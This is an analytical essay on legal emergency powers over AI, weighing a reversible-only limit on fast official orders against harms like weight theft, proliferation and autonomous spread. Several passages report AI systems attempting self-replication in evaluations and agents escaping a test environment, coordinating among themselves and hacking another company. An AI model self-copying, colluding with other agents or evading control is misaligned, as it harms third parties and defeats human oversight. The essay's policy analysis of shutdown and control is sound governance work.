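# When inaction is the irreversible choice in an AI emergency

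## Fast emergency power, reversible steps and harms that cannot be undone

Emergency powers over AI are legal powers that let officials order a developer, or whoever runs the computers hosting a model, to act at once when an AI system seems to threaten serious harm. Many proposals for such powers would let officials act quickly only through orders that can be undone later, so an official could quickly order a model paused but not deleted. Critics reply that this limit biases officials toward doing too little, because some of the harms they are trying to prevent may be just as permanent as any order they could give.

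In a hypothetical case, an official learns late one night that a large file has been moving from an AI developer's data centre to a rented server at a hosting company. The file may be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone with a copy can run. It may also be a backup that someone forgot to announce, and the developer's engineers need until morning to find out. Investigators who have gained access to the server find that it is set to send everything on it to addresses abroad in one hour.

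The official may order only steps that someone can undo. Cutting the data centre's network link is reversible and stops further copying, but it leaves what is already on the server. The investigators can switch the server off, but whoever rents it can switch it on again, and the hosting company does not answer the phone. Wiping the disks cannot be undone, and it would also destroy the files of the hosting company's other customers, some of whom may have no other copy.

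An hour is a plausible time limit for responding to an AI emergency. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in about 13 minutes. At OpenAI, responders must pause suspicious activity by an AI agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

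### Fast and slow authority

Fast authority is the power to give a binding order within minutes to days, before a court, legislature or full hearing has considered it. The official in the example has this power. Slow authority is the power of a court, legislature or independent panel to decide after hearing evidence from both sides. Under the reversible-only limit, fast authority covers only reversible steps, and anything permanent has to wait for slow authority.

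Officials can under-react, by doing too little or acting too late when the danger is real, or over-react, by doing too much when the danger is absent or small. The official has to decide whether to wipe the disks before knowing whether the file on the server is a forgotten backup or the weights. Wiping the disks is an over-reaction if the file is a backup, but leaving them alone may be an under-reaction if it is the weights.

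### Reversibility as a matter of degree

A reversible step is an order whose main effects officials can later undo with tolerable losses, such as pausing a model or cutting a network link. An irreversible step is one whose main effects nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a model or destroying hardware. The qualifiers "main" and "tolerable" matter because no order is fully reversible. For example, the hours a model spends switched off cannot be recovered.

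The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) made the same point about environmental law in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. On a more useful description, irreversibility may be a continuum, and what matters is how much it costs and how long it takes to restore the earlier state. The word "irreversible" also mixes description with judgement. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates its thermodynamic, medical and economic senses and asks whether each only describes or also evaluates. "Tolerable cost" plainly evaluates, so when a statute uses such a phrase, somebody has to decide what is tolerable.

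How reversible an order is depends on what can be restored, what is lost in the meantime, and how long restoration takes. Lifting a pause restores the model in full, but it doesn't undo a deadline that a customer missed. The timing depends on institutions as much as on engineering, because somebody has to agree to lift the order, and a pause with no stated end can become close to a ban. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's models. A settlement in private letters restored access, and the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticizes the failure to publish the conditions for restoring it.

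The table sorts eight possible orders by these questions. The times are rough estimates and assume that the authority is willing to lift the order.

| Order | What comes back | Cost | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle a model | Full speed | Slower service in the meantime | Minutes |
| Switch off one capability, such as running code | The capability | Users who depend on it stop work | Minutes to hours |
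| Pause a model for everyone | The whole service | Lost business, and worse where hospitals or utilities rely on the model | Hours |
| Cut a data centre's network link | Service for every customer in the building | Falls on bystanders too | Hours |
| Power down a data centre | Machines and stored files, but not unsaved work | The same, plus a slow restart | Days |
| Shut down part of the power grid or the internet | The network, but not lives lost meanwhile | Enormous | Days to weeks |
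| Delete every copy of a model | Nothing, unless the developer trains it again | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Many months |
| Destroy AI hardware | Replacement machines, but not files stored only there | The price of new chips | Months to years |

The three mildest orders come from the graduated measures in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would also require the developer to preserve the weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists grid shutdowns among the last resorts it suggests for further research, along with electromagnetic pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area.

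Whether an order can be reversed is a separate question from how much harm it does. Engineers can switch a grid or a network back on, so a crude reading of the limit would permit an order to shut it down. Yet Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, concluded that an internet shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and probably still not work fully, because the internet has so much redundancy. Wiping one rented server is far more permanent but usually far less harmful. Losing a wisdom tooth is Sunstein's example of a permanent but minor loss. A limit based only on whether an order is permanent therefore needs a separate check on how much damage the order does while it lasts.

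### Three harms that may be beyond recall

Weight theft happens when someone copies a model's weights without the developer's permission. The developer still has its own file, and there is no single stolen object for the police to recover. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. In distillation, by contrast, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's without copying the weights. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that US agencies accuse China-based companies of distilling American models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of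 weight theft as of December 2025, though it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Proliferation is the spread of copies of a model's weights to holders whom nobody can fully trace or compel to give them up. It can start with theft, a leak or a developer's decision to publish the weights. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, allows that authorities might still step in if only a small group has the file, but they could hardly verify that no member had passed it on. Verified deletion is an unsolved problem even inside the developer's own buildings, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a sense of "irreparable" that fits this case, in which something can perhaps be done but outsiders may never know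 whether it is enough. Barnett also grades fifteen developments that could make governments lose their ability to restrain AI. The release of a catastrophically dangerous model is rated "almost impossible" to reverse, while losing track of existing AI chips is rated merely "difficult". These grades are one researcher's judgement.

Autonomous spread is when an AI system copies itself, or sets up running instances of itself, on machines its developer does not control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete copy as one that includes the weights, the application code and the software environment around them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that frontier systems have already attempted to copy themselves in controlled evaluations. Outside the laboratory, though, such a system would have to get its weights out or recreate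 them, and might then need a lot of hardware. Escaping a test environment is easier. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's systems did so in July 2026, when they hacked into another AI company.

How hard a spreading AI system would be to recall depends on where it has gone. In Barnett and colleagues' hopeful scenario, it has reached a few data centres that officials can locate and switch off. In the bad scenario, many copies run on home computers or on a network of hijacked machines, and finding them all may be effectively impossible. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, add that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident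 should trigger an emergency response, so officials may lack an agreed signal to act on. However, some systems could spread widely and still be incapable of large-scale harm.

### The objection step by step

The objection concerns emergencies in which one of these harms is under way or close. It runs as follows.

1. Some AI emergencies end, within hours or days, in a grave harm that nobody can undo.
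2. In some of these, no reversible step would prevent the harm before slow authority could decide, while an irreversible step would have a real chance of preventing it.
3. The reversible-only limit forbids fast authority to take the irreversible step, however probable and however large the harm.
4. The limit does not forbid fast authority to let the harm happen. An official who does too little has broken no rule.
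5. In such emergencies, therefore, the limit rules out one irreversible outcome (the official's act) and tolerates another (the harm) without comparing the two. It favours inaction.

The standard economic argument for keeping options open does not justify the limit in these cases. In a 1974 version by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, which Sunstein recounts, a government is unsure whether to open a virgin redwood forest to loggers. It can log the forest later but can never restore it, so it is worth giving up some benefit now to wait for better information. Only logging is permanent in that example. When every option risks a permanent loss, Sunstein argues, the decision depends on how likely and how large each loss is. The official with the rented server is in that position, with strangers' files at risk on one side and perhaps a model's weights on the other.

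Most of the dispute is over the second premise, which requires both that an irreversible step would work and that reversible steps would fail. The most drastic tools seem unlikely to meet this requirement. Vermeer judged that existing technical options were unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide. Smaller irreversible acts taken earlier, such as wiping one server, are more likely to meet it. The conclusion is also narrow, because a rule that favours inaction in a handful of emergencies can still do less damage overall than giving officials full discretion, if those officials are often mistaken.

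### Tools, nerve and values

Critics of the limit tend to run three complaints together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One objection is that the limit leaves officials with too few tools. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises from 2025 that put the same scenario to four groups, with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former US government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. They wanted ways to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, and thought the government's ability to do so was poor. But they mostly lacked precise, reversible tools that nobody had built, and legal permission for permanent acts would not have supplied them. They also listed isolating possibly compromised data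 centres among the steps worth taking whoever had launched the attack. The exercises are better evidence of poor preparation than of a limit that is too strict.

Another complaint is that limiting fast emergency power to reversible steps makes officials timid, even when a reversible step would be enough. Reversibility is a matter of degree, so an official cannot be sure a court will later agree that an order was permitted, and may hesitate even to cut the network link. But the limit could also encourage officials to act early, because they know they can correct a mistake. Only the record of how officials behave in emergencies can show which effect is stronger.

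The objection about values is that limiting officials to reversible steps can lead to the worse outcome. The limit rules out permanent acts by officials without weighing them against the permanent harm they could prevent, whatever the size of either. A critic could raise this objection even if reversible steps had been enough in every emergency so far and officials had used them boldly, because the rule would still give the wrong answer in an emergency where they were not enough. Whether that answer is wrong depends partly on whether governments are more to blame for what they destroy than for what they fail to stop, and partly on how far to trust an estimate an official makes under pressure.

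There are four main answers to the objection. Defenders of the limit would keep it and accept some under-reaction in order to prevent permanent mistakes and abuses. Others would drop any fixed limit and have officials weigh the probable harms of acting and of waiting in each case. A third group would keep the limit in law but accept that an official might break it openly in an extreme case and then answer for it. The fourth answer is to write an exception into the law in advance, allowing fast authority to take an irreversible step in stated circumstances.

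## The case for allowing only reversible steps

The idea that emergency power should leave nothing permanent behind is older than AI. In the early Roman Republic, two consuls governed jointly, and each could veto the other. When a war or an uprising looked too dangerous for shared rule, one of them named a dictator with the Senate's approval. The dictator held nearly all the powers of the state for at most six months, and could call up every man in Rome and execute people without appeal. But he was appointed to rescue the constitution and had no power to change it.

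In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the political scientist Clinton Rossiter puts the number of Roman dictatorships at about ninety over three centuries and finds that nobody used the office to overthrow the republic. He also studied emergency rule in Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and drew up eleven tests for it. The sixth, a precursor of the reversible-only limit, is that emergency measures "should never be permanent in character or effect". Lasting changes should wait for elected representatives in calmer times, because changes are much easier to make in a crisis than to undo afterwards. Under the other tests, emergency power must be necessary, someone other than its holder must declare the emergency, and there must be a provision for ending it. Every use of the power must have a basis in law and go no further than the crisis demands, and the people in charge must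 represent the whole public and answer afterwards for what they did. Someone other than the holder must also declare the emergency over, the powers must stop when the crisis does, and government must return as nearly as possible to its earlier form.

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino restated the Roman idea in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). They argued that emergency power is conservative, in that its holder may suspend ordinary rules to restore the constitutional order but may not change that order. They also observed that established democracies now mostly handle emergencies through ordinary statutes that give the executive special powers for a time. Proposals for fast authority over AI follow the same pattern. Defenders of the limit are what *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* calls "legalists", who want every response to a crisis to stay within the law and who place constraints on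 emergency powers.

A limit with no exceptions is stricter than the limits in these sources. The Roman rule protected the constitution, but a dictator could still execute prisoners, which is permanent. Rossiter's examples under the sixth test are new laws and the sentences of emergency courts. He also allows a permanent act if it is indispensable, provided the government takes it openly and later wins the approval of the people or the legislature, as with Abraham Lincoln's emancipation of slaves during the American Civil War.

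Defenders of the strict version have a practical reason to rule out exceptions, since it is usually easier for a judge to tell whether an order can be undone than whether an emergency was grave enough to excuse one that can't. Rossiter found that executives tend to ask for more power than they need, and blamed loose wording for part of the trouble in Germany's Weimar Republic. Article 48 of its constitution let the president take the "measures necessary" to restore public order. Presidents and their cabinets decided what was necessary, and they used the article more than 250 times in about thirteen years. Officials could stretch an exception for indispensable acts in the same way.

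### Correctable mistakes and temporary power

Officials who act within hours will sometimes be wrong, and a reversible order lets someone correct the mistake. In June 2026, the US government quickly issued an order against Anthropic, which it later lifted. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models three days after the company had released one of them to the public. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities.

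The shutdown ended without anyone having to settle that argument. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and the public model was back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. If the government had ordered Anthropic to delete the models, the company might have won the argument and still had no models to restore.

However, an order that can be undone won't necessarily be undone. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies what must be preserved or when operation may resume. According to Computer Weekly, a proposed UK amendment would fill part of this gap by letting data centres challenge a shutdown in the High Court and requiring them to reduce the risk and start monitoring for incidents before they reopen.

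Courts may also be lenient with the officials they review. In *G.R. No. 171396* (2006), the Supreme Court of the Philippines listed all eleven of Rossiter's tests when it reviewed President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo's declaration of national emergency. But when it considered the facts behind the declaration, it asked only whether she had acted arbitrarily, not whether she was right. A court applying the same standard could easily uphold a mistaken pause.

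Defenders also expect the limit to make emergency power less worth abusing. Someone who wants to stay in office or ruin a competitor needs lasting results, and the effects of a temporary order should mostly end when the order does. A president may be able to get rid of an unfriendly company by destroying its weights and chips, but would gain only a few weeks by pausing its model.

The Roman record fits this argument but is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about fifty of the ninety dictators took office to fight a war. About twenty took office to run elections, and one did so in 363 BC to hammer in a ritual nail during a plague. Rossiter thinks only the sacred character of the office can explain why nobody turned it against the republic, and an AI statute can't make an office sacred. Sulla and Caesar later took the title with no outside limit on their terms, so the old limit did not restrain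 people strong enough to discard it.

A temporary order can also secure a permanent gain. Suppose a government pauses a popular AI model for the last two weeks of an election campaign, knowing that the opposition relies on it far more than the governing party does. The government lifts the pause the day after the vote, but the election result stands. A court might hold that the order's main effect was on the election result, which would make the order irreversible and therefore forbidden, but it would have to rule before polling day.

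Weimar Germany is a real case of the same weakness. Article 48 allowed the president to suspend basic rights only temporarily, and parliament could demand that any measure be revoked. But the president could also dissolve parliament. William Quirk's introduction to the 2002 edition of Rossiter's book calls this combination the drafters' "fatal mistake". Adolf Hitler used the article in 1933, and Rossiter concludes that powers designed to defend the republic played a considerable part in destroying it. To prevent this, Rossiter wanted elections to go ahead on schedule during emergencies wherever possible, as they did in the United States in 1864 and 1944. Because reversibility alone doesn't protect an election, an AI law could also require a court hearing before polling day for any order likely to affect the vote.

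### Evidence and postponed decisions

Investigators can examine a paused model but not a deleted one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes how to preserve the weights. The provider takes a snapshot and computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, so investigators can later prove they have the original. If the provider updates or retires the model without taking a snapshot, the version that did the harm may no longer exist when investigators look for it.

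Early accounts of an AI incident can be badly wrong. When OpenAI's systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the first reports described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Perez cites later reports, from late August, that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. An official who wiped every machine on the first night might have destroyed the records that corrected the first reports.

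Keeping a model's weights is not always enough for investigators to reproduce what it did, because a model may behave differently each time it runs. They also need its logs and the data it was drawing on, so a pause order should also require preserving them.

Sometimes officials can preserve the evidence and still delete the file. Investigators could copy about 4.5 terabytes from the rented server in the hour they have, assuming the link speed in Barnett's transfer estimate. If the disks hold less than that and are fast enough, the investigators could seal a complete copy and then wipe the server. The other customers would get their files back, and the wipe would be reversible. The drawback is that somebody would have to guard another copy of the weights.

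The most direct reply to the objection is that the limit only postpones the irreversible decision. If an official pauses a model tonight, a court can still order its deletion next week, whereas deleting it tonight would leave the court nothing to decide. On this view, the limit reserves permanent acts for a decision-maker who will have heard both sides, rather than favoring inaction.

This reply works only if the danger can wait as well. Suppose the harm will be complete in *h* hours, reversible steps can delay it by *d* hours, and slow authority needs *s* hours to reach a decision. The decision is still worth something when slow authority makes it only if

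*h* + *d* > *s*.

For a model that runs only in its developer's data centre, a pause can delay the harm for as long as the pause lasts, so the condition is easy to meet. On the rented server, *h* is one hour. If the investigators can't copy the disks in time and the renter keeps switching the machine back on, *d* is close to zero, while the court may not open for another ten hours. By then the files will have gone abroad, so the limit will in effect have ruled out the irreversible step.

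The argument from evidence fails in the same case. Good logs may help investigators learn exactly how the weights were stolen and prevent the next theft, but they won't bring the weights back.

A postponed decision can lose much of its value before the harm is complete. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could quickly improve algorithms just by running, without new training. If thieves have such a model, a court that deliberates for three months may be ruling on a much greater danger than the one it first heard about.

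### Earlier steps and a faster panel

Defenders of the limit can respond by acting while *h* is still large, or by making *s* smaller.

Acting early is attractive because AI systems usually run in data centres, where, as Barnett and colleagues note, they are fairly straightforward to shut down. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals, as a running indicator of catastrophic risk. After a worrying result, officials could immediately order a mild step, such as throttling the model, and then order a pause or cut the network link if the signs got worse. In the server example, the best time for a reversible step was when a large unexplained transfer began. The copying could be over in minutes, so the network cut would probably have to be automatic.

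Legislators have not fully adopted this approach. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a "covered incident". One such incident is loss of control over a model, which officials might catch early. Another is unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, which would allow an order only after the harm had occurred.

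Acting early also means acting on weaker evidence, so officials would pause harmless models more often. They would make fewer permanent mistakes but more temporary ones. That is probably a good exchange when a pause costs a company some sales, but a worse one when hospitals depend on the model.

Officials also need tools that work. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and analyzed 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. As in the RAND exercises, permission for irreversible steps would not supply a missing tool, but early reversible orders would need working tools too. Most of these incidents were probably far milder than the emergencies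 this report considers.

Some governments have found ways to make slow authorities act faster in an emergency. Rome could usually install a dictator within two or three days. Bagulaya (2024) describes how the 1987 Philippine constitution, which followed a long dictatorship, attached a "time fuse" to martial law and set deadlines for the legislature and the courts. A Congress in recess must convene within 24 hours of the proclamation, and the Supreme Court has 30 days to rule on a challenge. Those deadlines are short enough for a rebellion but far too long to stop a file transfer.

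The equivalent for AI would be a small independent panel on call day and night. It could hear the official and the developer by video within the hour and authorise or refuse a permanent step. More emergencies would then meet the condition above, and the official still could not act alone.

Even with a faster hearing, though, the panel would know little more at midnight about the file on the server than the official does. Review by people with no stake in the order would still help prevent abuse, but it would do less to prevent honest mistakes. A faster panel is also less of a slow authority. If it can approve a wipe after a twenty-minute call, the rule is close to allowing an exception with one more person's approval. Even that call would take longer than copying the weights over a fast link. Against a theft that quick, defenders of the limit have to rely on reversible steps set up beforehand,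 and accept the loss if those fail.

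## The case for weighing costs without a fixed limit

Defenders of the limit accept in advance that some thefts will succeed. Their critics reply that nobody should accept a loss before knowing how large it is. On this second answer to the objection, the permanence of an order counts against it, perhaps heavily, but the official must also weigh the other harms. If waiting would probably do more harm than wiping the disks, the official should wipe them.

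### Inaction as a choice

An early American statement of this view came from a dispute over cedar trees in Virginia. Cedar rust, a fungus that alternates between red cedars and apple trees, destroys the leaves and fruit of apple trees but does not reduce the value of the cedars. Its spores spread over at least two miles. Virginia had many millions of dollars invested in apple orchards and little commercial use for cedars, so a 1914 statute let the state entomologist order owners to cut down infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. One group of owners offered to prove that losing their ornamental cedars would cost them at least $5,000 to $7,000, but they received $100 towards removing the trees and could keep the wood.

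The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the owners in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Justice Stone wrote that Virginia had to choose between two kinds of property, and that doing nothing while the rust spread through the orchards would have been "none the less a choice." A state in that position may destroy one kind of property to save another that its legislature considers more valuable to the public. The official with the rented server is in a similar position, because leaving the disks alone is also a decision about whose loss to risk.

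The case gives less support to fast authority. Virginia's legislature had weighed cedars against apples years earlier. The entomologist had to investigate and give the owners written reasons, and the owners could appeal to a court before suffering any penalty. The Court also accepted that no milder method would work. Slow authority had approved the permanent step before any trees were cut down, so a defender of the reversible-only limit could agree with the whole judgment.

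*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) warns that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm. One of Sunstein's examples comes from American appeal courts, some of which used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and so readily ordered projects to stop. They made an exception when stopping a project would itself do irreparable damage. For example, blocking a logging road might keep foresters from removing diseased trees, and the infection could then spread through national forests.

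The appeal courts had kept the presumption as a default rule and added an exception to it. In the 1980s the Supreme Court rejected the presumption, left no default in its place, and told judges to balance the harms in each case. People who want officials to weigh harms in an AI emergency are asking for a similar approach, but officials would have far less time than judges.

### Risks on both sides of a rule

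The broadest defence of this approach comes from two American law professors writing about terrorism. In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that a government in an emergency should be free to use any legal instrument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies. In extracts reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they describe a frontier at which any gain in security means giving up some liberty, and say that a well-functioning government moves along it as threats come and go. They argue that judges should almost always defer to the government because they know less about the threats.

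The frontier, where more security requires less liberty, constrains only a government that has reached it. Restating the argument in *Security and Liberty*, Vermeule (2014) noted that a government below the frontier can improve both at once. The RAND exercises suggest that AI emergency policy is well below the frontier, since more precise shutdown tools would stop more harm and spare more bystanders.

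Vermeule's *The Constitution of Risk* extended the argument from security policy to the design of legal rules. In Harvard Law School's summary, he objects to rule-makers who notice that officials could abuse a power and then write the law as if they certainly would. He wants them to consider the risks of action and inaction together. He calls this the "mature position", a term from the economist Albert Hirschman, who added that the worst is not always sure to happen.

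In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, a chapter of that book, Vermeule sorts the arguments against precautionary rules into four kinds. All four apply to the reversible-only limit, though not equally well.

A precaution may be futile because people ignore it when it matters. Alexander Hamilton predicted that a proposed ban on peacetime armies in the early United States would be ignored, since Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both raised troops when they faced insurrections. Under the reversible-only limit, an official might call a wipe reversible, and a frightened court might agree. Vermeule finds that American judges in a crisis have often read "clear" authority for the president into statutes that were far from clear.

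A precaution may also increase some other risk. The main complaint against the limit is that it protects the hosting company's customers but leaves the weights exposed. A precaution may instead increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Hamilton thought tyranny had perhaps grown more often from weak constitutions, whose leaders seized extra powers in an emergency, than from strong ones. Similarly, a disaster that officials had no power to stop could lead a frightened legislature to grant far broader powers than anyone now proposes. This is the most speculative of the four arguments. Vermeule's evidence comes mainly from Latin American presidencies, and he admits that scholars dispute it.

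The last argument is that courts can deal with abuses after they happen. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1928 that the power to tax "is not the power to destroy while this Court sits", meaning that judges could strike down a destructive tax. This argument works poorly for permanent orders, because a court can order a tax refunded but can only award money to a company whose model no longer exists.

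### A rule for comparing two orders

In 1950 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of weighing into a single line. To decide whether a restriction on speech was lawful, courts should compare it with "the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability". An official in an AI emergency needs two more pieces of information: how much of the harm each available order would prevent, and how much of it would arrive before a slower body could decide. The following symbols stand for these quantities. (The letter *s* now means a share of the harm, and no longer a number of hours.)

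- *p* is the chance that the alarm is real.
- *L* is the loss if the alarm is real and nobody acts.
- *r* is the share of *L* that the best reversible step prevents.
- *s* is the share of *L* that the best irreversible step prevents.
- *F* is the share of *L* that would fall before slow authority decides.
- *K* is the cost of the irreversible step, and *k* the cost of the reversible one.

If the official takes the irreversible step now, the cost *K* is certain. If the alarm is real, some harm also gets past the order. The expected cost is

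*K* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*.

Alternatively, the official can take the reversible step and leave the rest to slow authority. Suppose that slow authority always decides correctly. If the alarm is false, it lifts the order, and the only cost is *k*. If the alarm is real, it replaces the reversible step with the irreversible one and pays *K* then. Until that moment only the reversible step has been holding back the harm, so *F*(1 − *r*)*L* gets through. Of the remaining harm, the irreversible step lets through the share 1 − *s*. The expected cost is

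*k* + *p*[*F*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *s*)*L* + *K*].

Subtracting the first cost from the second shows that acting irreversibly now is better when

*pF*(*s* − *r*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*K* − *k*.

The left side is the extra harm the official can expect to prevent by taking the irreversible step early, and the right side is what the official can expect to save by waiting. With probability 1 − *p* the alarm is false and nobody incurs *K*, but the reversible step incurs *k* either way.

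"Quasi-option value" is economists' term for the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision to learn more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a numerical example of a choice much like Arrow and Fisher's, between preserving a forest and clearing it for farming. If the government waits and the forest turns out to be valuable, preserving it brings 320 and clearing it brings 140. If the forest turns out to be worth little, preserving it brings only 60 and clearing it still brings 140. A government that waits can choose the better option in either case, but it gains nothing from the delay if it learns nothing about the forest's value.

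### Three worked cases

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* = 0.2, *L* = 1,000, *s* = 0.95, *K* = 60 and *k* = 5. The right side of the rule is then 0.8 × 60 − 5 = 43, so the official should act irreversibly only if doing so early would prevent more than 43 units of expected harm.

In the table's first row, a strong reversible step prevents 90% of the loss, all of which would otherwise occur before slow authority could decide. In the other two rows, a weak reversible step prevents only 30%, and the harm strikes at a random moment, five days away on average. If that moment follows an exponential distribution, the chance that the harm has struck within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/5), which is 0.95 for a court that takes 15 days and 0.05 for a panel that takes six hours.

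| Situation | *r* | *F* | Left side | Right side | Cost of irreversible step now | Cost of reversible step first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reversible step | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 43 | 70 | 37 | Wait |
| Weak reversible step, 15-day court | 0.3 | 0.95 | 124 | 43 | 70 | 151 | Act |
| Weak reversible step, 6-hour panel | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 43 | 70 | 33 | Wait |

The probability, the possible loss and the harm done by the irreversible step are the same in every row, so the answer depends only on how well the reversible step works and how quickly the slow authority decides. With the weak reversible step, the official should wait for any body that can decide within about two days. This supports the proposal by defenders of the limit for a panel on call day and night.

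An official considering an irreversible step should compare it with the best reversible step. In the first row, doing nothing has an expected cost of 200, from a 20% chance of losing 1,000. The irreversible step has an expected cost of 70 and the reversible step 37, so an official who compared the irreversible step only with doing nothing would order it by mistake. The case for a permanent order therefore depends on *s* − *r*, the difference between what the two steps prevent. An official who has evidence that wiping a server would stop 95% of the harm also needs to know how much the best reversible step would stop. That is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between theft and autonomous spread.

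The difference can also vanish because the irreversible step is ineffective. If the thieves have already copied the weights from the rented server to other machines, wiping the server prevents almost nothing. *s* is then as low as *r*, so the left side is close to zero however terrible the loss. The same applies if Vermeer is right to doubt that drastic tools would work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide.

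If the server holds the only stolen copy, the rule gives the opposite answer. The files will leave before the court opens, so *F* is 1, and if no reversible step works in time, *r* is close to zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the left side is about 190, so the official should wipe the disks. But the customers' files might be worth far more than 60, and the official may be unable to find out within the hour.

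Assuming that slow authority decides correctly makes waiting look better than it is. If a panel wrongly dismisses a real alarm, the reversible step ends and the rest of the harm follows. In the table's last row, acting at once becomes the better choice if the panel wrongly dismisses more than about one real alarm in five. Posner and Vermeule would press this point, since they doubt that judges can improve on the government's choices in an emergency.

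### Guessing under pressure

The rule needs a value for *p*, and an official deciding at midnight may have no good basis for one. Vermeule himself distinguishes risk, where a decision-maker can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where any probabilities are "ungrounded hunches". The hosting company's official may never have seen a theft of weights and has no record of similar alarms from which to estimate *p*.

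People who favour weighing can reply that the official doesn't need an exact figure. Rearranging the rule gives the probability above which acting irreversibly is better:

*p*\* = (*K* − *k*) / (*K* + *F*(*s* − *r*)*L*).

In the worked cases this threshold is 50% for the strong reversible step, 8% for the weak step with the 15-day court, and 60% for the weak step with the 6-hour panel. An official who can only place the chance between 10% and 40% would still get a clear answer in each case. The reply fails when the plausible range includes the threshold. The official must also estimate *r*, *s*, *F* and both costs, though not all of these need to be precise either. For example, with the 15-day court, the official should act unless the reversible step would stop more than about 72% of the loss.

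Fear may bias all the guesses in the same direction. The panic theory, as Opinio Juris' extracts call it, holds that frightened officials overrate the benefits of security and underrate the costs of the measures they take. Posner and Vermeule answer that fear can also improve decisions by overcoming inertia, and that judges panic as well. Vermeule adds that people can also panic about government power. A judge who remembers a notorious abuse may block even a justified order.

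This answer works against the idea that judges are naturally calmer than officials. It works less well against a fixed limit, because legislators can write one years before any emergency, when nobody is frightened. Vermeule responds that people often write such rules just after a scandal and focus too much on preventing a repeat. He accepts, though, that a fixed precaution could be the best way for officials to decide in some fields, depending on which errors they tend to make.

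### Losses too large to weigh

Some AI emergencies might threaten a very large number of deaths, and a large enough *L* can outweigh everything else in the rule. Suppose that *L* is 1,000,000, the chance that the alarm is real is 1 in 500, and the reversible step would stop 90% of the loss. With the other numbers as in the table's first row, the left side is 100 and the right side is about 55. Under the rule, the official should then take the irreversible step, even though the alarm has a 499 in 500 chance of being false. Someone could therefore get a company's model destroyed by describing a large enough disaster.

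Hand's test produced an example of this in 1951, when the U.S. Supreme Court adopted it in *Dennis v. United States*. The Court upheld the convictions of defendants who had conspired to organise the Communist Party to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. It reasoned that a society that cannot defend itself against armed attack from within cannot protect any lesser value, and that with so much to lose, even a small chance of revolution could justify a conviction. In 1969 the Court moved to a fixed rule that protects such speech unless it is meant to produce an imminent crime and is likely to do so.

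Vermeule argues that later cases show fixed rules of this kind giving way when a threat looks serious enough. In 1979 a federal court blocked a magazine article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, although nobody had plausibly shown that its publisher intended imminent harm. The case resembles the problem of stolen weights, because nobody can take back a bomb design once readers have it. But the injunction could be reversed, and the court stretched the free speech rule without having to destroy anything.

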